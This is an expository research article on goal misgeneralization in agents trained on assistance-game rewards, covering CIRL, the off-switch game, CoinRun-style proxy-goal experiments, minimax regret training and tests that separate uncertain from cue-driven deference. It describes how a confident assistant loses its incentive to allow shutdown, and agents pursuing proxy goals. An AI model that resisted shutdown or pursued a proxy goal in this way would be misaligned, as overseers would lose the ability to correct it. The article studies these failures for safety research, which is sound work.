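# Goal misgeneralization in agents trained on assistance-game rewards

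## What is an assistance game, and how should a good assistant act in one?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of one agent helping another. A human has a goal, an assistant (in most of the papers, a robot) tries to help, and both receive the same reward, which depends on that goal. Only the human knows the goal. Computer scientists proposed the model as an alternative to the usual way of building an artificial intelligence (AI) system, in which a designer writes down an objective and the machine maximizes it. Written objectives are often wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats the textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, and whose best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. The assistant in an assistance game is not given such an objective and has to learn what the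 human wants by watching, asking or waiting for a correction.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists three principles behind the approach. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

One of the two main starting points for the idea is *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), which describes hidden-goal decision problems. At the start of each episode, a person picks a goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. The person follows a fixed rule of behaviour, which "need not be optimal in any sense", and counts as part of the assistant's environment.

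Two years later, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player, who can choose actions with the assistant in mind. They called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), after inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. If a robot infers from a person's morning routine that coffee is rewarding and adopts that reward as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself, when the person would like it to make the coffee. Hadfield-Menell told Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, that CIRL is the simplest base case of an assistance game. Other work, including *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), treats CIRL as just an older name for assistance games.

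### The parts of the game

The game has a set S of world states, a set Aᴴ of human actions and a set Aᴿ of assistant actions. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state once both have acted. The game also has a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, specifies what the human wants in a given episode. θ can be any information that specifies this. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) suggests that in a coding task, θ could be the set of tests that the finished program should pass.

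An episode begins with a randomly drawn starting state and θ. Both players know the probabilities of the draw, but only the human sees θ. At each step t, the human takes an action aₜᴴ, the assistant takes an action aₜᴿ, and both receive the same reward, R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ). The players act at the same time in the original CIRL game, though the human goes first in some later versions.

A policy is a rule that maps what a player has observed to that player's next action. The human's policy πᴴ can use the current state and θ. The assistant's policy πᴿ can use only the history of states and actions. A pair of policies has a joint expected return,

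J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ],

which is the reward the pair collects on average over draws of θ and everything random that happens afterwards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best assistant for a given human is the one whose policy makes J as large as possible, and the literature calls that policy a best response.

The assistant does not see rewards in this set-up. If it saw its reward after every move, it could find the goal by trial and error and would need the human less. Some variants do let the assistant see rewards. In the repeated game studied in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the assistant sees the reward for the pair of actions just played, but not what any other pair would have earned.

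### Why a belief is all the assistant needs to remember

If the human's policy is fixed, the assistant's problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of an agent acting when part of the state is hidden. Laidlaw and colleagues credit this reduction to a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and others.

1. With πᴴ fixed, the human is a mechanism that produces actions with known probabilities once the state and θ are given.
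2. Treat the pair (s, θ) as the full state of the problem. The assistant sees s. It does not see θ, which stays the same for the whole episode.
3. Each human action is then evidence about θ. The assistant starts with a belief b, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, and updates it by Bayes' rule: the new b(θ) is proportional to the old b(θ) times πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), the probability that a human with that θ would have done what this one just did.
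4. Everything still to come (the human's later actions, the later states, the rewards) depends on the past only through the current s and θ. The assistant does not know θ, so it weighs the possibilities by b. Two histories that end in the same state with the same belief therefore offer exactly the same prospects, and nothing is lost by forgetting which of them occurred.

The last step is an instance of what Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, calls a classic result about POMDPs. The CIRL paper proves the stronger result that, even if the human and assistant choose their policies together, some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief. These theorems establish that a belief is sufficient for acting optimally, but they do not establish that every policy that earns a high reward computes one.

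An example from the same paper shows how an assistant should update its belief and act on it. The human wants office supplies, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a paperclip, with 1 − θ the value of a staple. The human goes first and can make two items. The assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. At the start, every θ is equally likely. Suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips otherwise. If the assistant sees two staples, its belief becomes uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Because it will get no more information, it should act as though θ were 1/6. It should therefore make 90 staples, which are worth 75 on average, compared with 50 for 50 of each and 15 for 90 paperclips.

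The example also shows why it matters that the human is a player. A human with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples, so making two staples gives an immediate 1.02, while making one of each gives 1.00. If the assistant expects people to make what they like best, it will respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9 to this human, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. Giving up 0.02 now therefore gains 4.1 later, so a sensible human makes one of each to teach the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that with optimal play the human makes one of each for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas a human who ignored the assistant would do so only at exactly 0.5.

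Step 3 used the human's policy, and an assistant that has that policy wrong can update its beliefs correctly and still do harm. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example with toy blocks. The human wants one of two four-block shapes, an L or another one, and two blocks are already stacked. For the L, the next block can go on top or at the side. For the other shape, it has to go at the side. The assistant assumes that the human acts as if working alone and picks at random between equally good moves. The human wants the other shape, but the assistant initially gives it a probability of only 1/4. The human puts a block at the side. That move was certain under the other shape and had probability 1/2 under the L, so the assistant's belief in the other shape rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4. This is still less than half, so the assistant finishes the L. It would also have done so if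 the human had put the block on top. Whenever the assistant's starting belief in the other shape is below 1/3, the human has no move that prevents this mistake.

An assistant that expects to be taught gets this right, because a human who wanted the L would have made the unambiguous move and built upwards. So a good assistant needs both a belief about the goal and a decent model of how people reveal their goals. The need for that model is easy to overlook when the assistant is given the correct πᴴ, as it is in the theory.

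### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known argument for uncertain assistants. In the game, an assistant is considering an action with value U to the human, and only the human knows U. The assistant can act at once, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the assistant off, which yields 0.

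Let U be +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. Suppose instead that the assistant waits and the human is rational, permitting the action exactly when it is good. The action then goes ahead with probability 0.6 and yields 10, and otherwise the human stops it and the result is 0, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

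Waiting therefore gains 4 over the next best option. In the paper's general formula, this gain is the smaller of the assistant's average loss from never acting (here 0.6 × 10 = 6) and its average loss from always acting (here 0.4 × 10 = 4). Both losses are positive as long as the assistant thinks the action might be good and might be bad. Waiting is then strictly the best choice, so the assistant allows shutdown without a separate rule requiring it.

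The same formula shows how the incentive fades. Keep the stakes at plus or minus 10 and let the assistant grow more confident that the action is good:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

An assistant that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting for the human's decision, and it loses if the human sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether U is positive or negative. With the original odds, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4. If the assistant is 99% sure that acting is right, waiting is better only if the human is wrong less than 1% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, as here, an assistant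 that leans towards acting should wait exactly when the human is less likely to be wrong than the assistant is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence and welcome it in some cases. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. They also prove that waiting is optimal for an assistant that is certain of U only if the human is perfectly rational. Critics have emphasized this result because an assistant can be certain of U and still be wrong.

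Deference means waiting for permission, asking, accepting correction or allowing shutdown instead of acting on one's own best guess. In the off-switch game, deference is uncertainty-driven, which means the assistant defers because its belief is still spread over several possibilities, and defers more or less as that spread grows or shrinks.

### How a network learns to play

Nobody solves large assistance games exactly. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best assistant policy is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means hopeless for big problems, even when the world itself behaves deterministically. The practical substitute is to train a neural network by trial and error. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the plain version of the loop for an assistant that helps to build houses in the video game Minecraft:

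1. The training program draws a θ, here a particular house, from a collection of goals.
2. A human model, which is a simulated person, receives θ and starts building.
3. The assistant's network receives the observable state, but not θ, and outputs probabilities for its next action. It may also carry a memory of earlier steps.
4. The program does know θ, and computes the reward from it: +1 for a correct change to a block and −1 for a wrong one.
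5. After a batch of episodes, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights by small gradient steps, so that actions which led to more reward become more probable.

In its simplest form the adjustment to the weights w is proportional to

Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log πᴿ(aₜᴿ | hₜ; w),

where hₜ is the history up to step t and Gₜ is the discounted reward from step t onwards. Laidlaw and colleagues used a refined relative of this rule called proximal policy optimization, and their own method, AssistanceZero, also trains the network to predict rewards and the human's actions.

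The formula contains actions, histories and rewards, but not the belief b(θ). Suppose one network updates a distribution over goals and another reacts to some pattern in the human's behaviour. If both give the same action probabilities after every history that comes up in training, they earn the same return. Training of this kind scores only behaviour, whereas the theory includes the belief in the solution. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that building such a system would involve explicit Bayesian inference to track uncertainty about objectives, combined with some form of policy optimization. The plain training loop has only the policy optimization.

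*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for systems that answer questions: no training strategy whose feedback depends only on behaviour can guarantee an agent that honestly reports its beliefs, even if the feedback in training is never wrong. The agent may instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would mark as true, which looks the same as honest reporting while the evaluators are always right. The theorem is about reporting beliefs, so it does not transfer directly to an assistant that builds houses or writes code. It also does not show how likely the agent is to learn the wrong habit. But it relies on the same gap between what an agent does in training and why it does it.

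### The wrong goal from the right reward

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent is trained on a correct reward but, in new situations, competently pursues a goal other than the one the reward specified. This can happen when a proxy goal requires nearly the same behaviour as the true goal during training, and so earns nearly the same reward, but requires different behaviour elsewhere.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from two more familiar failures. One is misspecification, in which the designers wrote a faulty reward. The other is a loss of competence in a new setting, which is often less dangerous than competent pursuit of the wrong goal. The paper notes that which of several equally good solutions a network learns depends on the model's inductive biases and on chance, such as the random starting values of its weights.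 Under the paper's definition, a system has a goal if its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, whether or not anything inside it represents the goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) adds the term "distinguishing situation" for a situation in which pursuing the proxy goal can mean doing badly by the true one. If such situations are rare in training, a policy that follows the proxy loses very little reward there.

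In an assistance game, the correct reward is the human's own, so the assistant's true goal is to serve θ, whatever θ turns out to be. Suppose an assistant is trained with simulated users who hesitate and hedge whenever their request is ambiguous and speak plainly otherwise. An assistant that asks when its belief is split between two goals will do well with these users, and so will one that asks whenever the user sounds confused. The second assistant shows cue-driven deference, meaning that it defers in response to a surface feature that accompanied uncertainty in training. The two behave differently when a user states an ambiguous request with complete confidence. The first asks which meaning the user had in mind, while the second acts on whichever meaning was more common in training. The second would also have no particular reason to accept a correction that came in an unfamiliar form.

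The off-switch game's result protects people only if their assistant is of the first kind, or close enough to it in the situations that matter. The theory of optimal play does not settle whether gradient descent on an assistance-game reward produces that kind of assistant or one with habits that merely earned the same reward in training, so this has to be tested empirically.

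## How can an agent trained on a correct reward learn the wrong goal?

Goal misgeneralization can occur without a hidden goal or a human partner. The first demonstrations used simple video games with a fixed reward, where the mechanism is easier to see than in an assistance game.

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and tries to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method also used to train assistants. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward was correct. But in every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents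 still jumped and dodged well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

If the coin is always on the right during training, "get the coin" and "go right" call for the same moves, so the reward does not favor either goal. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the true goal when the proxy is easier to learn, either because it relies on simpler features (an agent can go right without learning to recognize a coin) or because it gives the agent feedback more often.

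Besides the existence of a proxy, they name one other precondition. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that carry over to new levels, because otherwise the agent memorizes sequences of moves. They consider both conditions weak, since almost every real problem meets them.

When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more reliably. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere in the level. They also made the coin invisible to an agent trained in the original way. The agent's score barely changed, because it had been getting coins only by bumping into them.

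The agents may have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level rather than to go right, since either goal would explain their behaviour. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and kept going right in all of them. Yet its critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values to positions at the wall. Whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference to those values. The same agent had therefore learned two different proxies, and inferring its goal from the critic would have led to a wrong prediction of its behaviour.

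### How this differs from a flawed reward and from incompetence

The CoinRun agent scored badly in the new levels on the same reward it had trained on, whereas an agent that exploits a flawed reward scores well on it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both problems can occur together if designers specify a goal imperfectly and the agent then generalizes badly.

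Incompetence is harder to rule out as the cause of an agent's poor performance. Langosco and colleagues proposed testing whether the agent's path is better explained by pursuit of some goal or by an arbitrary fixed rule. If the goal explanation fits better but the reward is low, the agent has the wrong goal. They applied the test to two policies in a small grid world. One walked reliably to the place where the goal used to be, and the probability that it was a goal-seeking agent was above 0.999. The other had memorized its route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, and its probability was 0.07. The calculation becomes intractable in larger worlds, so in practice researchers mostly judge by watching what the agent does. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be able to do the intended task in the new situation, at least after a little tuning.

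### Mazes, keys and chests

In Langosco and colleagues' first maze game, the cheese was always in the upper right corner while the mouse was being trained. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. These agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer reliably in the corner.

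In the second maze game, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and was then tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, a count that excludes trials where the line was in its way. Whether this was a mistake is debatable, because the training reward was consistent with pursuing either the colour or the shape. The choice counts as misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to pursue lines.

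In a third game, the agent picked up keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest gave reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

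### An agent that followed the wrong partner

Researchers built these games to produce the failure, so the results give little evidence of how often it happens when nobody is trying to cause it. Shah and colleagues found one case that arose in another team's project on learning by imitation.

The agent in that project moved through a three-dimensional world and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It received a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. In some training episodes, a partner bot visited the spheres in the right order and then dropped out at an unpredictable moment. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order once the bot had gone. It got no direct reward for following the bot, although a secondary training signal trained it to predict the bot's position.

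The test paired the agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it, was penalized repeatedly and scored far below a policy that moved at random. It could see its past rewards, so it had enough information to stop following the bot and explore.

This example is the closest of the early ones to an assistance game, because the agent learns what to do from someone else's behaviour. The partner had always been right in training, so the agent never had to judge whether to follow the partner. An assistant usually has less information than this agent had, because the assistant does not see its rewards.

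An agent can also face a new situation just because it runs for longer than it did in training. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around and concentrated on shields. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters early and then kept favoring shields over apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not make this mistake. The paper's other cases include a language model that asked the user at least one question even when it already had all the information it needed.

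### Why more training may come too late

Shah and colleagues tested whether an agent that keeps learning after deployment corrects itself. Their agent learned continuously, without resets, in a small world with up to ten trees, and earned reward for each tree it chopped down. Trees grew back faster when more were left. By the paper's formula, the chance of a new tree was about 0.29 with nine trees standing, 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. The best long-run policy is therefore to chop less when trees are scarce.

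At first the agent was so bad at chopping trees that any improvement increased its reward, so its experience fitted "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" equally well. Once it was skilled enough for the difference to matter, it cut down every tree in most copies of the world, then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned restraint. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, it never recovered, because it could learn nothing more once the trees were gone.

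In this case, the only evidence that the goal was wrong came from the damage the agent did by pursuing it. Continued training can correct a proxy goal if the agent's mistakes are survivable and the rewards after them are still informative, but neither condition is guaranteed.

### How rare can the distinguishing situations be?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues stated the pattern in these examples as a theorem. They use "level" to mean a situation an agent can be in. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal gets a return on the true goal that is more than C below the best possible. For a mouse that always found its cheese in the corner, a level with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

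Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. The worst case has α close to 0 and β close to 1. Returns run from 0 to 1. Since training in practice never quite reaches the optimum, the theorem covers every policy whose average training return is within ε of the best.

**Theorem 1.** If α is at most ε, then some policy is within ε of optimal in training and optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, but its return on the true goal in deployment is more than βC below the best possible.

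The proof has four steps.

1. Take a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere and that, in each distinguishing level, does so in one of the ways that cost more than C.
2. In non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, by definition.
3. In distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, which is the whole range of returns. These levels are a share α of training, so its average loss in training is at most α, and therefore at most ε.
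4. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, so it loses more than βC on average.

If α and ε are both 0.01, β is 0.9 and C is 0.8, a policy within 1% of perfect in training can lose more than 0.72 in deployment. The condition on α is stricter than it needs to be. If pursuing the proxy loses only 0.2 in a typical distinguishing level, the average training loss is 0.2α, so the proxy stays within a tolerance of 0.01 until distinguishing levels reach 5% of training. A mildly harmful proxy can therefore persist through more distinguishing levels than a disastrous one.

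Theorem 1 establishes that a misgeneralizing policy can pass as good enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left out the inductive biases that determine whether training actually finds such a policy, and turned to experiments for that. They trained agents in three grid worlds with α between 0.00001 and 0.1, as well as 0 and 1, and tested them on distinguishing levels only. Standard training, which draws levels from a fixed mix, gave these results:

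| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed to learn the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

When distinguishing levels made up a smaller share of training, the agents still did well in ordinary levels, but in distinguishing levels they scored well on the proxy and badly on the true goal. In CoinRun, a 2% share was enough. The share needed differs about tenfold between games that look much alike, so a figure from one game is a poor guide to another. Much longer training helped only slightly in the one game where the paper reports trying it.

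### Training where the agent does worst

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also studied a remedy called minimax regret training. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible return there minus the return it gets. Standard training in effect minimizes average regret over a fixed mix of levels, while minimax regret training minimizes regret under the worst mix an adversary could choose.

**Theorem 2.** If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, then its return on the true goal in deployment is within ε of the best possible, for any α and β.

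The deployment mix is one the adversary could have chosen, so a policy's regret in deployment cannot exceed its worst-case regret. An agent that can see which level it is in could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. Regret in deployment is therefore at most ε. If the mouse's policy ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps moving the cheese away from the corner until the policy learns to look for it.

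An adversary that minimized the agent's reward would not work as well as one that maximizes regret. It could pick mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Every policy scores zero in such a maze, so the mouse learns nothing there. Regret is also zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to pick it.

Real training methods only approximate this adversary. One method stores and replays levels in which the agent's estimated regret is high, and a more flexible one also edits the stored levels to make new ones. In the corner game, agents trained with any of these methods learned the true goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, whereas standard training needed about 10%. The editing method did best when a program solved each maze to calculate the exact regret. It then succeeded in all three games at every positive α tested, down to one level in 100,000.

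Such a program is available for few real tasks. Without it, the methods estimated the best possible return in a level from the highest return the agent had achieved there. In the game with keys and chests, agents rarely achieved a high return by chance in levels with few chests, which made the estimates unreliable. The editing method did worse than standard training in this game. When α was zero, replaying levels could not help, because there were no distinguishing levels to replay. Editing levels could help, but only if the edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

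### What the guarantee assumes

Theorem 2 does not require anyone to know the proxy goal in advance, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train in distinguishing levels once the adversary has found them, and that the reward is correct in those levels. They concede that the second assumption may fail in practice, because a written reward may well be wrong in rare corner cases.

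Both theorems also assume that the agent can see which level it is in, but an assistant cannot, because it does not see the human's goal. An appendix to the paper extends Theorem 2 to agents that see only part of their situation, with a weaker guarantee.

For example, suppose two levels look identical, but going left earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and going right does the opposite. The best an agent can do against an adversary is to choose at random, which gives it an expected regret of 0.5 in either level. Training cannot remove this irreducible regret. Now suppose the agent will be deployed in different levels, where it can see everything and could act perfectly. A policy that also has a regret of 0.5 in those levels still has a worst-case regret of 0.5, so it is a minimax solution, and minimax training gives no incentive to improve it further.

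The general guarantee in the appendix is a return within ε + g of the best possible, where g is the irreducible regret of the worst mix minus that of the deployment mix. In the example, g is 0.5. An assistant trained on some hopelessly ambiguous requests could therefore still serve people badly when their requests were clear. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refined rule that would improve the other levels once the worst case could get no better, but they did not test it on this problem.

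If no distinguishing level is available before deployment, the agent will need other help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor what to do in unfamiliar situations. This consistently improved their performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had already made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that its internal state did not represent the coin. If so, the agent would not notice that a coin was in an odd place, and so would not ask for help. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on an agent's own uncertainty, because the agent may have learned to ignore what it should be uncertain about.

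### Which of several goals does an agent learn?

The theorems do not predict which goal an agent will acquire when several fit its training. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that learned to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. If an agent only ever sees a red cross, its training fits both the goal of reaching red objects and the goal of reaching crosses. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. The researchers then presented each agent with pairs of objects and recorded which one it reached first. The main analysis covered 108 agents and 276 pairs, with 100 episodes for each pair.

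The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, and the scores predicted which object the agent favoured in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

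This seems to contradict the result in which an agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but the individual results suggest an explanation. An agent trained on a red cross gave more weight to shape than to colour, while an agent trained on a red diamond gave more weight to colour. The preference depends on how easily the network learns the particular features present, so a general ranking of colour and shape would have given the wrong prediction in one of these two cases.

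Agents also kept valuing features of their first goal after they had trained on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new features.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the current goal until it reaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn. After training on a red diamond, red and diamond are each worth 0.5. If training then switches to a red cross, red already supplies 0.5, so red and cross share the remaining 0.5. Red is now worth 0.75, cross 0.25 and diamond still 0.5. An agent trained only on the red cross would have valued cross at 0.5. In this simplified version, the agent would prefer its old goal, now worth 1.25, to the new one, worth 1.

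The full model, which lets some features be easier to learn than others, correctly identified the favoured object in about 88% of the clear-cut pairs. Accuracy fell to 77% when the model used only the last stage of training, but was 87% when it used all the stages and ignored their order. This suggests that the earlier stage mattered a good deal, but that when it occurred mattered little. All the agents used one kind of network in one kind of maze, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once. They are interested in language models, which also go through several stages of training, but they have not tested their model on any.

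In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that could search the web or run code. The training data had 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which code is useful. The reward depended only on the final answer. In one experiment, they added an irrelevant tag that looked like a web index entry to every factual question. When they later added the tag to school mathematics problems, the share on which the model searched the web rose from 0.9% to 40.1%.

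Tagging the mathematics problems in training did not produce a comparable rise in needless code. The model had become much better at the factual questions but hardly any better at the mathematics, and Yang and colleagues conclude that a model learns such shortcuts only for tools it has learned to use well. The tag's content also mattered, since needless searches rose by at most 3.5 percentage points when the tags on the factual questions suggested programming.

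This closely resembles cue-driven deference, with a web search in place of a question to the user. It is not quite goal misgeneralization, because the model was nearly as accurate on the school problems with the web index tag (83.0%) as without it (84.4%). The needless searches lowered accuracy so little that a reward for correct answers did almost nothing to discourage them. Yang and colleagues nearly eliminated them by having a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. The model then searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics problems, with or without the tag.

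## How can an assistant that reacts to cues be told from one that is uncertain?

The language model that searched the web in response to an irrelevant tag lost almost no reward by doing so. An assistant that asks its user questions in response to an irrelevant cue may lose just as little. Suppose a user tells an office assistant to send a document to Sam, and the office has two Sams, one in accounting and one in sales. Choosing the right Sam earns a reward of 1, and choosing the wrong one earns −1. The assistant can also ask which Sam the user means and then send the document correctly, which earns 0.8 because the question takes up some of the user's time.

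Let q be the probability the assistant gives to the likelier Sam. Sending the document to that Sam without asking is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1 on average. Asking is better when 2q − 1 < 0.8, or q < 0.9. An assistant with uncertainty-driven deference behaves as if it applied this threshold to its belief. One with cue-driven deference might instead ask exactly when the user hedges ("maybe this should go to Sam?").

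Suppose that in training, users never hedge when they name someone like Priya, whose name is unique, and nearly always hedge when they name one of the two Sams. The user is equally likely to mean either Sam, so q is 0.5 for an ambiguous request.

| Kind of request | Share of training | Uncertain assistant | Assistant that reacts to hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, in plain wording | 69% | Acts, earns 1 | Acts, earns 1 |
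| Ambiguous, in hedged wording | 30% | Asks, earns 0.8 | Asks, earns 0.8 |
| Ambiguous, in plain wording | 1% | Asks, earns 0.8 | Guesses, earns 0 on average |
| All requests | 100% | 0.938 | 0.930 |

The assistant that reacts to hedging loses 0.8 in each ambiguous episode with plain wording, but these episodes are so rare that its average loss is only 0.008. If they make up 60% of requests after deployment, its average loss rises to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

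The rare episodes are also a noisy training signal. Half of the assistant's guesses are right, and a right guess earns 1, more than asking would have earned. Asking earns more only on average over many such episodes. In the grid worlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, agents needed distinguishing situations to make up between about 1% and 10% of the total to learn the true goal, so it is unclear whether 1% would be enough here.

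The cue's reliability also matters. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues used an instruction about answer format as the cue. When every training question with this instruction called for a web search, adding it to difficult mathematics problems raised the rate of needless searches by 21.7 percentage points. The increase was 11.7 points when 80% of the training questions with the instruction called for a search, and zero at 70%. They trained only one model per setting, so the exact threshold may not mean much.

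### A reliable cue is also evidence

Reacting to hedging can be correct. Suppose an assistant cannot see the address book, so it does not know which names belong to two people. In the training mix above, 70% of requests are in plain wording, and only one in 70 of those is ambiguous. If this assistant acts on all the plainly worded requests, it will be right about 99.3% of the time, well above 90%, so it should act when the wording is plain and ask when the user hedges. Its belief is correct given what it can see, but it behaves exactly like the assistant that merely reacts to hedging.

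For the same reason, training an assistant to ignore hedging would be a poor remedy. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) found that training language models to disregard hints such as "I believe the answer is B" reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones.

The two policies compute different things, so they generalize differently. An uncertain assistant treats hedging as one piece of evidence about what the user wants, which other evidence can outweigh, whereas a cue-driven assistant asks a question whenever the user hedges. An observer can't tell them apart as long as users hedge exactly when their requests are ambiguous.

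Psychologists have the same difficulty with people, who often combine uncertain information almost as well as Bayes' rule allows. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argue that near-ideal performance is only weak evidence of Bayesian reasoning. A person could, for example, achieve it by learning through trial and error how to respond to each combination of circumstances, in effect building a look-up table. They propose testing for transfer instead, by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the person adjusts without a chance to relearn. A Bayesian reasoner should adjust at once, whereas someone relying on a look-up table would have no entry for the new case.

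### Five ways to separate them

Similar tests would work for the office assistant. Each one changes something about the situation after training has ended.

| Change | Uncertain assistant | Assistant that reacts to hedging |
|---|---|---|
| A clear request in hedged wording | Usually acts | Asks |
| An ambiguous request in plain wording | Asks | Guesses |
| A wrong recipient costs 9 instead of 1 | Asks when q is below 0.98 instead of 0.9 | Does not change |
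| 95% of documents for a Sam now go to accounting | Stops asking which Sam | Still asks if the user hedges |
| Several weak hints suggest which Sam it is | Asks until the hints add up to 90% | Takes no account of them |

Tests of wording are easy to run on language models, since they need only pairs of requests that differ in tone. If the assistant asks about a clear but hedged request, that is weak evidence that it is reacting to cues. Hedging always went with ambiguity in training, so even a good reasoner might suspect that a second Priya is missing from the address book, and it would be right to ask if this left it less than 90% sure. An ambiguous request in plain wording is more revealing, and the mistake there is also more serious, since a guess loses 0.8 in reward and a needless question loses only 0.2.

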